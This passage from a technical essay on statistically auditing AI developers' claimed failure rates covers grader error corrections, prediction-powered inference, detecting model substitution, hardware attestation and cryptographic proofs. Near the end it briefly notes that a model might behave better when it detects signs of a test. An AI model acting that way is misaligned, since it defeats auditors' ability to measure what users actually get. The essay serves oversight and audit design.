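Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes more judgment. OpenAI's clinicians, for example, disagreed about roughly one in four of ChatGPT's answers. Factual questions usually have a right answer, but the grader may not have it. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used machine-learning benchmarks are wrong. An auditor using an answer key with that many mistakes could not confirm an error rate below 1%, because even a perfect model would appear to fail on about 3.3% of the questions.

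Auditors can still test a claim when graders disagree, as long as the claim names a grading procedure. A developer might count an answer as a failure if at least two of three trained graders, following a published guide, mark it as one. The audit then uses the panel's verdict the way an election audit uses the correct reading of a ballot. Another panel might decide some answers differently, but if the auditor draws panels at random from the same pool of graders, the sequential test still works as a test of how often such panels find a failure. Critics may think the guide is too lenient, but they would know what the rate measures.

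### How grading errors distort a rate

Human grading is slow, so developers and researchers often have another AI model grade the answers. These graders vary a lot. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's verdicts on which of two answers was better in 68.34% of cases. Choosing between two decent answers is probably harder than spotting a dangerous one, so a model might do better at grading failures. But model graders have systematic biases. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, confident answers and the grader's own answers.

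When failures are rare, even a very good grader can get the failure rate badly wrong. Suppose 0.1% of answers are failures, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Among 100,000 answers, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and also flags 999 of the 99,900 good answers. The measured failure rate is 1,089 in 100,000, or about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A developer that had truthfully claimed a rate below 1% could not get the claim confirmed.

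Missed failures have the opposite effect. If a grader never flags a good answer but catches only half of the failures, a model that fails 1.8% of the time will appear to fail 0.9% of the time. With a large enough sample, the sequential test would almost certainly confirm a false claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time. The test's 5% risk limit covers only errors due to chance in drawing the sample.

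High agreement with human graders doesn't rule out either problem. The grader in the 0.1% example agrees with a perfect human grader on 99.0% of answers, but a grader that passed every answer would agree on 99.9%. Cohen's kappa is more informative because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The first grader's kappa is about 0.15 out of 1, and the second's is zero.

Arawjo found that researchers often report a high agreement figure and then run ordinary statistical tests on the model's grades. In simulations, these tests produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real model grader with "substantial agreement" produced a false result that looked highly significant.

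### Correcting the measured rate

The standard correction comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. If c is the share of failures that the grader catches and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then

true failure rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

In the example, (1.089% − 1%)/(0.90 − 0.01) gives 0.1%, the true failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to model graders. It estimates c and f from a calibration set, a smaller group of answers that people have also graded.

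The result is very sensitive to f. If the calibration set put f at 1.05% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.04%, less than half the true value. If it put f at 1.1%, the corrected rate would be negative. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the grader in their confidence interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − f)²

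where θ is the corrected failure rate, p is the measured rate, n is the number of answers the model graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration set.

An auditor can make the first term negligible by having the model grade more answers, but reducing the other two takes more human work. With 1,000 good answers in the calibration set, the 95% interval in the example runs from zero to about 0.8%, no matter how many answers the model grades. If people graded 1,000 random answers and found one failure, they could put the rate below about 0.56% without using the model.

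Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human grading alone for the same number of human grades. If the grader correctly grades 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, the correction does better only when the failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. With 99% accuracy on both, the failure rate still has to be above about 1%. They also tested seven current model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough there for the correction to beat human grading, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

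#### Reusing a calibration set

An auditor could save work by measuring c and f once and using them for every model, but this is safe only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on each model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption on answers to exam questions, using Youden's J, which equals c − f and is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one.

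Two graders judged math and biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. In biology, one grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than chance. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any calibration mismatch. In one comparison, using the same calibration set for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An auditor should therefore recalibrate the grader for each model, and probably for each new version.

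### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), a model grades a large set of answers and people regrade a random sample of them. The auditor subtracts the model's average error in the sample from the percentage it flagged in the whole set, and doesn't need to estimate c and f. Suppose the model flags 1.09% of 100,000 answers. In a sample of 2,000, it flags 1.15% and people find failures in 0.10%, so it overstates the rate by 1.05 percentage points. The corrected estimate for the whole set is 0.04%.

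The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, but it can be imprecise. A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human failure rate in the sample and adjusts it by only a fraction of the difference between the model's two rates. That fraction is near zero for a poor grader. The table shows how many human grades each version needs to match the precision of human grading alone, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It assumes a grader that catches 90% of failures and has graded a very large set.

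| True failure rate | Good answers wrongly flagged | Human grades needed, plain PPI | Human grades needed, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1% | 1% | 109% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,000% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 110% | 57% |

With PPI++, the same grader reduces the human work by 80% when half the answers are failures, but by only 7% when one in 1,000 is. Plain PPI would multiply the work by ten in the second case. In this setting, the saving from PPI++ equals the squared correlation between the model's grades and the human grades. Arawjo recommends using a model grader only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. By that standard, this grader is too poor to use for estimating a failure rate of one in 1,000, although it would be worth using if it flagged only 0.1% of good answers.

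A model grader can be more useful for sorting answers, as in stratified sampling. In the same example, people could read all 1,089 flagged answers and find the 90 real failures, then read a random sample of 2,995 of the 98,911 unflagged answers. If none of the sampled answers failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged answers are failures and that the overall failure rate is below 0.19%. People would grade about 4,100 answers, compared with an average of about 11,600 for a polling audit with the same limit. However, the grader missed ten failures, so there is about a one in four chance that the sample would include at least one of them, and people would then have to read more answers.

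### Testing a claim with an imperfect grader

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same null hypothesis as a risk-limiting audit, that the failure rate is at or above the limit. It then calculates how often the grader would flag answers if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. With a limit of 1% and the grader from the example, that is 1% + 0.89 × 1%, or 1.89%. The auditor confirms the claim if the grader flags clearly less than 1.89% of answers, after allowing for uncertainty about c and f.

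This test is more likely than human grading alone to confirm a true claim only if the grader is good enough. Under the paper's formula, a grader that catches 90% of failures must wrongly flag fewer than about 0.22% of good answers when the limit is 1% and the true failure rate is 0.5%. Feng and colleagues also found that PPI usually did better than their own method, but they still recommend theirs, partly because it shows auditors how the grader goes wrong.

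The guarantee is weaker than a risk limit. Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control the error rate in finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a calibration set of 1,000 random answers would contain about five failures, too few to estimate well what share of failures the grader catches.

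### Methods from financial and label audits

Financial auditors face a similar problem when software predicts which transactions are wrong and nobody knows how accurate it will be on a new company's books. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use such predictions without assuming they are accurate. A person checks each sampled transaction, and the method adjusts the result according to whether the software's prediction for that transaction was above or below average. These adjustments average zero, so they can't bias the estimate. The method uses earlier checks to set their size, and shrinks them toward zero if the predictions turn out to be useless.

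The audit estimates what share of the company's money is misstated, and stops when a confidence sequence is narrow enough. Unlike the Feng test, its error limit holds at every sample size and stopping point. Someone auditing an AI model could apply the method to answers instead of transactions, using a model's grades instead of the software's predictions. The method also weights transactions by value, so the auditor could give more weight to answers that would do more harm, although the result would no longer be a simple failure rate.

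Lin and colleagues developed a related method for checking labels and tested it on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya that experts had already corrected. The errors mattered because companies pay for conservation according to measured biodiversity, and the original labels overstated one diversity score by 65%. The method predicts which kinds of labels are likely to be wrong, sends more of those to experts, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The table shows how many expert reviews each method typically needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points.

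| Method | Median number of expert reviews |
|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, targeted sampling | 603 |
| Lin and colleagues, uniform sampling | 814 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, adjusting for predictions | 2,016 |
| An earlier confidence sequence, uniform sampling | 4,021 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, sampling by predicted error | More than 5,000 |

Most of the improvement over the earlier confidence sequence remains with uniform sampling, so it doesn't depend on knowing where the errors are. The last row shows the danger of using unreliable predictions to choose what to sample. An auditor checking a 1% claim would need an estimate far more precise than two points. Lin and colleagues also treat the experts' labels as correct, though they note that experts can be wrong.

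### Regrading the developer's results

A comparison audit uses the grades the developer has already assigned. Lindeman and Stark's procedure has auditors check, before sampling, that the individual results add up to the announced total. If the totals don't match, the audit can't proceed.

Suppose a developer claims a failure rate below 1% and publishes a grade for every answer in a test, with 0.5% graded as failures. As in the earlier example with a reported rate of 0.8%, only failures that the developer graded as passes count against the claim. For the claim to be false, they would have to make up at least 0.5% of the answers. The auditor can therefore confirm the claim after regrading 598 random answers and finding no such errors, because the chance of finding none if the claim were false is at most 0.995 to the power of 598, or just under 5%. A polling audit would need about 1,940 answers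 on average if the true rate were 0.5%.

Real graders will occasionally disagree, so the auditor can run the sequential test on discrepancies, with a limit of 0.5% on the discrepancy rate and a guess that the true rate is 0.1%. Confirming the claim then takes 747 answers if there are no discrepancies, and about 401 more for each discrepancy. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average is about 1,250 answers, which is still fewer than a polling audit needs.

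The saving disappears if the auditor is much stricter than the developer. If answers that the developer passed but the auditor would fail make up 0.5% or more of all answers, this test can't be expected to confirm the claim. Answers that the developer failed but the auditor would pass can compensate, but election auditors give disagreements in that direction less weight. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule, a one-vote machine error against the winner offsets only 60% of a one-vote error in the winner's favor. If a developer and an auditor agreed no more often than OpenAI's clinicians did, they would have to settle on a clearer guide before a comparison audit was worth trying.

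#### What developers would have to publish

Most voting systems can't give auditors a reading of every ballot, so election statisticians have studied what auditors can do with less data. Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* introduces ONEAudit, a method for cases where only subtotals are available. It treats the average result in a precinct as the machine's reading of each ballot there. If a precinct voted 900 to 100 for Alice over Bob, every ballot counts as a net 0.8 of a vote for Alice. These invented readings add up to the reported totals, so together they overstate the margin by exactly as much as the machine's real readings would, and auditors can use them in a comparison audit.

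Stark estimates that ONEAudit would have needed about 70 ballots to audit the 2020 presidential election in California, while an audit that hand-counted whole precincts and compared the subtotals would have needed about 26,700. Nearly all of the reduction comes from reading single ballots instead of entire precincts, since a polling audit that ignored the subtotals would have needed only about 72.

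Another of Stark's examples better shows how much finer reporting saves. It has 20,000 ballots, a lead of 1,000 votes and a risk limit of 5%. Half the ballots come from ten precincts that together are tied but individually lean heavily one way or the other.

| Results available to the auditors | Expected number of ballots |
|---|---|
| Overall totals only | 2,300 |
| A reading of half the ballots, plus subtotals for precincts that split 900 to 100 | 800 |
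| The same, but the precincts split 990 to 10 | 170 |
| A reading of every ballot | 125 |

Subtotals work well when nearly everyone in a precinct votes the same way. The equivalent for an AI model would be failure rates for separate policy areas, which many developers could easily publish. But if those rates ranged from 0.1% to 0.9%, knowing an answer's policy area would hardly help predict its grade, and an audit based on them would need almost as many answers as a polling audit. The audit gets the full reduction in sample size only if the developer provides a grade for every answer.

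The developer also has to give auditors the prompts, the answers and the grading guide. Some of this material is too dangerous or private to publish, but the developer could commit to the full list with a digest, as with a usage log, and show auditors only the entries they draw. The digest must cover the grades as well as the answers, or the developer could correct the grades in the sample and leave the rest wrong.

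Regrading can't show that the answers are genuine. A developer that took its test answers from a more careful model, or rewrote the bad ones before grading them, could grade every answer honestly and pass.

### Disputed answers

Some ballots have stray or half-filled marks that reasonable people read differently. A machine normally has to record one reading, which creates a discrepancy when an auditor chooses another. Fuller and colleagues propose that the machine instead list every reasonable reading or give each a probability. In simulations of a race with a 1% margin, using probabilities reduced the number of ballots auditors had to sample by more than 10%. The approach also helps auditors distinguish an ambiguous mark from a real malfunction.

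A developer could record disputed answers in the same way. If graders of 10,000 answers found 30 clear failures and disagreed about 40 more, the failure rate would be between 0.3% and 0.7%. A claim of less than 1% would hold no matter how the disputes were resolved, but a claim of less than 0.5% might not. The same limitation applies to elections, where the guarantees that Fuller and colleagues prove cover only candidates who would win, or lose, under every reasonable reading of the ambiguous marks.

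In another proposed method, each candidate's representative examines the ballots and submits a full list of how to read them. If two lists give different winners, they must conflict on at least one ballot, and an auditor who looks at that ballot can reject at least one of the lists. In the strictest version, the auditor checks one ballot to decide between two lists, two ballots for three lists, and so on. A practical version must allow for a few honest mistakes and so requires more ballots, but the number doesn't grow when the race is close. The method finds the true winner as long as there is one and at least one list contains only readings that the ballots support.

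Suppose a developer grades 10,000 answers and reports a failure rate of 0.5%, and a critic grades the same answers and reports 2%. Their grades must differ on at least 150 answers. If they differ on exactly 150, a referee can settle the dispute by reading only those. Both sides would first have to accept the same grading guide, because otherwise the referee would be choosing between definitions of failure. The referee would not see failures that both sides had passed, so an auditor should also check a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

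## Whether the model tested is the model people use

An auditor can draw a fair sample, grade every answer correctly, and still measure a system that ordinary users never get. A failure rate describes one model in one configuration, and the developer can change any part of that configuration between the test and everyday use.

| What can differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Users get a smaller or retrained model under the same name |
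| Compression | The company stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, to save memory |
| System prompt | Anthropic's model failed on 5.33% of harmful prompts through the API and 0.47% with the claude.ai system prompt |
| Filters | Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production |
| Routing | Claude Fable 5 passes some queries to a weaker model |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes the model pick unlikely words more often |
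| Later updates | OpenAI changed GPT-5 after release and kept the name |

Compression is often harmless, but it can make a model perform worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 8-bit versions of two Llama 3 models. The smaller model's score on a set of math problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while the larger model's score barely changed.

A company can also make a claim false by switching models for only some requests. Suppose the tested model fails on 0.2% of requests, and the company sends 10% of ordinary requests to a cheaper model that fails on 10% of them. The overall failure rate is 1.18% (0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10%), so a claim that the rate is below 1% is false, even though the tested model would easily pass.

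A random sample from the usage log contains answers from whichever model people actually used during the period it covers. The model tested may differ from the one people use when auditors send their own requests, or when people rely on an old result.

### How long a result stays valid

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of compliant answers on its hard test for psychosis and mania from 27% to 92%. An audit of the earlier version would have greatly overstated how often the new one failed. If an update made a model worse, an earlier audit would make the model look safer than it was.

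A result about a fixed list of prompts holds until something in the table changes, but a result about real usage can also go out of date because people start asking different things. An audit report should therefore name the exact version, settings and dates it covers, and should lapse when the developer changes the system. Repeating the audit takes little testing if the model is well below the limit.

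Even a small update can change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the update. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, briefly retrained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and could then detect a change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A detectable change in wording may not affect the failure rate, but an outsider can't know whether it does without testing again.

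### Statistical tests of a model's identity

Gao and colleagues designed their test for open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies offer as a service. These companies can save money by running a compressed or smaller version. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the company, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model.
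2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the two texts match.
3. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers from the same set. The auditor rejects the company's claim if they match much less often than chance would explain.

In simulations, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 Llama endpoints (an endpoint is a model as offered by a particular company) and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

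A deviation can have causes other than cheating. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the matching test flagged one provider's copy of Mistral in every trial. The provider's system was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and when the researchers restored it, the test flagged the copy in only 21% of trials.

Their own test sends each of 100 prompts from real users once to the provider and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model. It scores every answer by how unlikely the trusted copy was to produce its words, then ranks the provider's answer among the trusted copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from top to bottom. Sending the provider each prompt only once makes the audit harder for it to notice.

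Zhu and colleagues measured the detection rate averaged over every share of requests diverted, from none to all. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts that switched off a model's safety training, but about 5% for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, no better than the test's allowed false alarm rate.

#### Random numbers as fingerprints

When asked to choose at random, language models favor certain answers, and the favorites differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, for less than $35 in total.

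With all 40 combinations of question and language, the method can be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 queries, both error rates rise to 10.6%. The method could not distinguish Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, from an open-weight Qwen model. In ten of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the two providers' answers had clearly different distributions. But Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before answering, and the fingerprints need renewing as models change.

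*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that prompts a model for random strings, such as digits or coin flips. A classifier trained on answers from known models scores how typical each new answer is of the advertised model. If the classifier was also trained on answers from the substitute model, IRIS can estimate the share of requests diverted to the substitute, typically to within about four percentage points. Changing only the temperature barely affects the estimate, and Zhang and colleagues don't count it as substitution.

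IRIS misses some substitutions. In 54 of 272 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute, the two models were too similar for it to distinguish. Many of these pairs were related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, and a cheaper related model is a natural choice for a company trying to cut costs unnoticed.

### Why diverting only some requests works

If a company diverts a share s of its requests to another model, the distribution of its answers differs from the advertised model's by only s times the difference between the two models. The random variation in the answers stays about the same, so the number of answers an auditor needs grows roughly as 1/s². If the company diverts 10% of requests, the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers as if it had diverted all of them.

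The auditor needs fewer samples if the substitute often writes things that the advertised model almost never would. A single such answer is then strong evidence of substitution, so the number of samples needed grows only as 1/s. But the auditor must know how rarely the advertised model produces those answers, and measuring that can take thousands of reference samples.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often IRIS detected diversion with 80 queries. The figures leave out pairings that were too close to judge.

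| Share of requests diverted | Detected, substitute in IRIS's library | Detected, substitute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% |

Subtle substitutions are even harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from an 8-bit version, the matching test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

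Honest providers use different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, often without documenting them. An auditor must tolerate all these variations to avoid accusing honest providers, which makes detection harder. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) reports that once the matching and ranking tests allowed for these variations, neither ever detected a 10% diversion with 200 requests.

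*API-TAIL* introduces a test that first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, which accounts for most of the honest variation. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely for the advertised model. When 10% of requests were diverted to a substitute model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests and less than 16 cents in API charges. It never detected the diversion in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the model developer's own platform with the provider's usual settings. A developer whose new model did badly in audits could make the same switch.

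### When the developer has the only copy

Most of these tests were built to catch companies that host someone else's model, and they need a trusted reference. The ranking test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, while fingerprint methods can use a trusted endpoint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, describes a test that compares a reseller with a trusted endpoint, using five probes and 250 requests. For a closed model, the obvious trusted endpoint is the developer's own, which doesn't help in an audit of the developer.

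An auditor can still compare a developer's answers with each other. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same API as the reference, to check whether a model has changed. The same kind of test could compare answers given during an official audit with answers given to ordinary accounts. It could reveal that users were getting something different from what was audited, though it wouldn't identify the model.

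However, these tests start by assuming that the models are the same, so finding no difference may only mean that the auditor collected too few answers. To support a developer's claim, the auditor needs an upper limit on the share of requests that went to a different model.

*SLICE*, by Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), presents a method that produces a confidence sequence for the diverted share, a range that stays valid however often the auditor checks it. In this respect it is the closest of these methods to a sequential election audit. Cortinovis and colleagues tested it on mixtures of real answers from two sizes of Qwen3, with a 10% error limit. The method stayed within the limit, but the fixed-sample range from IRIS exceeded it when they checked that range continuously. To use the method, the auditor must be able to draw answers from both the advertised model and the suspected substitute.

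The upper limit on the share of diverted requests also has to be very low. Suppose the tested model fails on 0.2% of requests and the diverted requests could all fail. To guarantee an overall failure rate below 1%, the auditor must show that the company diverts less than about 0.8% of requests. With 80 queries, IRIS usually misses a diversion of 5%. An auditor can therefore use a statistical test of identity to detect some problems, but can't realistically use it to support a 1% claim if every diverted request could fail.

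A cooperating developer can make its model easier to recognize. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have an auditor assign each model a secret list of words, which the model uses slightly more often when it summarizes its reasoning. The auditor later counts those words. The count is evidence of which model wrote the summary, but a company could take the answer itself from another model.

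### Publishing a commitment to the weights

The simplest technical safeguard is for the developer to publish a hash of the weights file before the audit. If the developer later produces a file for inspection, anyone inspecting it can check whether it is the same one. The developer should also publish hashes of the system prompt, filters, routing rules and the program that runs the model, because a change to any of them can change the failure rate.

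An ordinary hash is quick to compute because a computer only has to read the file once. The commitments that some cryptographic proofs require take longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports roughly 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, on models with up to 13 billion weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about a day and a half, though the developer would have to do this only once for each version.

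A cryptographic commitment identifies a file but doesn't show that the developer uses that file to answer anyone's requests. The auditor needs secure hardware or a mathematical proof to show that.

### Attestation from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Nvidia offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell chips for AI. An audit could use it in five steps:

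1. The developer loads the program and the weights into the protected area.
2. The hardware and the protected program compute hashes of what has been loaded.
3. The hardware signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature, and compares the hashes with those the developer published.
5. The program signs each answer with a key that exists only inside the protected area, so the auditor knows where the answer came from.

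This shows that a particular program with particular weights produced the answer. The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the security of the hardware, and whoever checked that the program does what the developer says. Cai and colleagues point out that outsiders can make a meaningful comparison only if the software is open source and they have a way to obtain the right hashes.

The slowdown from secure mode looks modest. When Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with eight billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip, secure mode reduced its output by about 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with one request at a time. Secure mode could slow the largest models more, because they run on many chips, which must also protect the data passing between them. Cai and colleagues consider adoption by providers the main obstacle. The trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute,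 for instance, involved no commercial systems.

A dishonest developer could keep one attested machine for the auditor and send everyone else to another system. Ordinary users therefore need signed answers too. If the developer stores the signatures in a committed usage log, the auditor can draw random records and count any without a valid signature as diverted. If all of 373 such records have valid signatures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the developer diverted fewer than about 0.8% of requests, the limit required in the earlier example. If the signature covers a hash of the conversation, the auditor can check the signature without reading the conversation.

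Signed answers would also let users tell when an audit no longer covers the system they are using. The audit report would list the hashes it covers, and a user's software could warn them if the current system's hash doesn't match any of these.

### Proving that an answer came from the committed model

Cryptographic proofs can make the same connection without trusted hardware. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on a request to produce an answer, and computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to that request by fixed rules, produce that answer. The auditor can check the proof much faster than the developer can make it. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it.

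Making these proofs used to be prohibitively slow, and on ordinary processors it still is. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token text took nearly nine minutes for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Systems that use graphics chips have become much faster. The figures in *Sable* (2026) imply that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs about six and a half minutes per 1,000 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. Sable needs about 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a model with 32 billion weights. Part of that gain comes from a faster chip, and Sable's proofs don't yet hide the weights.

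Another recent system, FlashProve, does hide them, and takes a similar amount of computing time per weight in use. It works on a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. At the same rate, FlashProve would take about 28 seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100 for a model that uses 50 billion weights per token. This rate is based on texts of about 1,000 tokens. Long conversations would take more time per token, because the work of relating each token to the others grows with length.

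At these speeds, proving every answer would be very expensive, but an auditor needs proofs only for a sample. An average audit in the 1% example checks 620 answers. At 1,000 tokens each, proving them at Sable's rate would take a single chip between two and a half and just over four hours. The developer would have to commit to all its answers before the auditor chose the sample, so that it couldn't prepare only the ones it expected to prove.

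Checking only part of each calculation takes even less computing time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate number the model computed, then reveals the numbers along one path through the network. For a Llama model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. However, the auditor gets weaker evidence than a full proof would give, and each check reveals some of the weights, which a developer of a closed model might not accept.

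All these proofs require a calculation that can be repeated down to the last rounding error, and commercial services don't usually work that way. When Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to several services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. A developer would probably have to change how it serves ordinary users before it could prove afterward which model produced their answers.

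A model's word choice is partly random, so a developer could also generate 20 answers to the auditor's request, send the safest, and truthfully prove that the committed model wrote it. Both sides can prevent this by setting the random numbers before the developer sees the request, for example with the coin-flip protocol that auditors could use to draw records. Attestation can also prevent it if the approved program generates only one answer.

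### A fixed model is not a fixed set of ballots

Election audits work partly because the people under audit can't quietly replace the ballots, and attestation gives auditors a similar assurance about the model. But attestation also makes the audit depend on a chip and the company that made it. Election experts try to avoid this kind of dependence by using paper ballots, which let officials check a result without trusting any computer. A cryptographic proof comes closer to the independence that paper provides.

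Neither method shows whether the requests are representative. A developer could correctly attest to its model and still have the auditor test it on easy prompts. The grading could also be wrong, since a signature shows where an answer came from but not whether it was harmful. And if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the auditor will get answers that are genuine and signed but better than the ones users get.

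A developer could also cheat within the approved program, for example by including an instruction to take extra care with requests from the auditor's account. The hardware would still sign the answers and the hashes would still match, so someone independent has to read the program and the system prompt before anyone relies on the signature.

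## What happens when an audit does not confirm the claim

Even with a fair sample, correct grading, and certainty about which model produced the answers, an auditor may be unable to confirm the developer's claim. The claim may be false, or it may be true but the sample too small to confirm it. Election officials resolve this uncertainty by counting every ballot by hand. Nobody can check all of a model's possible answers, because the model accepts any text and can answer the same text differently each time.

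Audits will leave some true claims unconfirmed. In the 1% example, an auditor testing a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% has about a one in ten chance of still having no result after roughly 1,000 answers. If the budget runs out at that point, someone has to decide what happens to the claim.

An election audit can limit risk because the hand count replaces a wrong result. If a developer could keep publishing an unconfirmed figure, a false claim would remain public whatever the auditor found.

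### Substitutes for a full count

| Response | Does it limit the chance that a false claim stands? |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the claim | Yes, but readers lose true claims too |
| Publish a corrected figure | Yes, if the auditor sets the figure from the sample |
| Take a larger sample | Only if the claim is suspended in the meantime and the auditor continues the same test |
| Delay the release | Yes, for claims that auditors can test before launch |
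| Impose a penalty | No, unless the developer must also correct or withdraw the claim |

The simplest rule is that a developer must withdraw every claim the auditor can't confirm. A false claim then survives only if the audit wrongly confirms it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Election officials couldn't use this rule, because somebody has to take office, but a developer can do without a published failure rate. But readers would then know nothing about the rate, and developers would often have to withdraw claims that are true by a narrow margin.

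A corrected figure is more useful than a bare report that the audit did not confirm the claim. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate below 1%, and an auditor who decided in advance to grade 2,000 answers finds 20 failures. The auditor can't confirm the claim, but can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.45%. An auditor who wants to be able to stop at any time needs a confidence sequence, which gives a somewhat higher limit. Unlike the total from a hand count, the corrected figure is only an upper limit. The true rate might be 0.8%, in which case the original claim was correct.

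The auditor can also keep sampling, as long as they continue the same test and carry over the running number. But each new test gives a false claim another chance, of up to 5%, of being confirmed. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one confirms it could reach 23%. A developer could exploit this by hiring five auditors and publishing the best report, or by making a trivial change to the model after each failure and having it audited as a new version.

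Repeated attempts could share a single 5% allowance, with 2.5% for the first audit, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later audit. In the 1% example, the first audit would need 459 clean answers in a row instead of 373, and the second would need 545. This works only if the developer must register every audit before it begins.

Making confirmation a condition of release protects users as well as readers. A model that failed on 1% or more of the test requests would have at most a 5% chance of being cleared for launch. But an honest developer whose model fails just under 1% of the time could wait a long time for confirmation, and auditors can't check a claim about real usage before launch. The developer could release the model to a limited group first and let auditors sample their conversations, although that group might not use it the way the general public would.

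A fine reduces what a developer stands to gain from a false claim, but it doesn't correct the figure. It also requires a different test, because fining developers for every unconfirmed claim would punish some honest ones. The auditor should start by assuming that the claim is true, as in the audit of token billing. Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of at most 1%, and the auditor bets that the true rate is 2%. Each failure then doubles the running number, and each pass lowers it by about 1%. The auditor rejects the claim if the number reaches 20, which would take around 800 answers on average for a model that fails 2% of the time. The chance of wrongly accusing a developer whose rate was 1% or less would be at most 5%.

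### When auditors can grade everything

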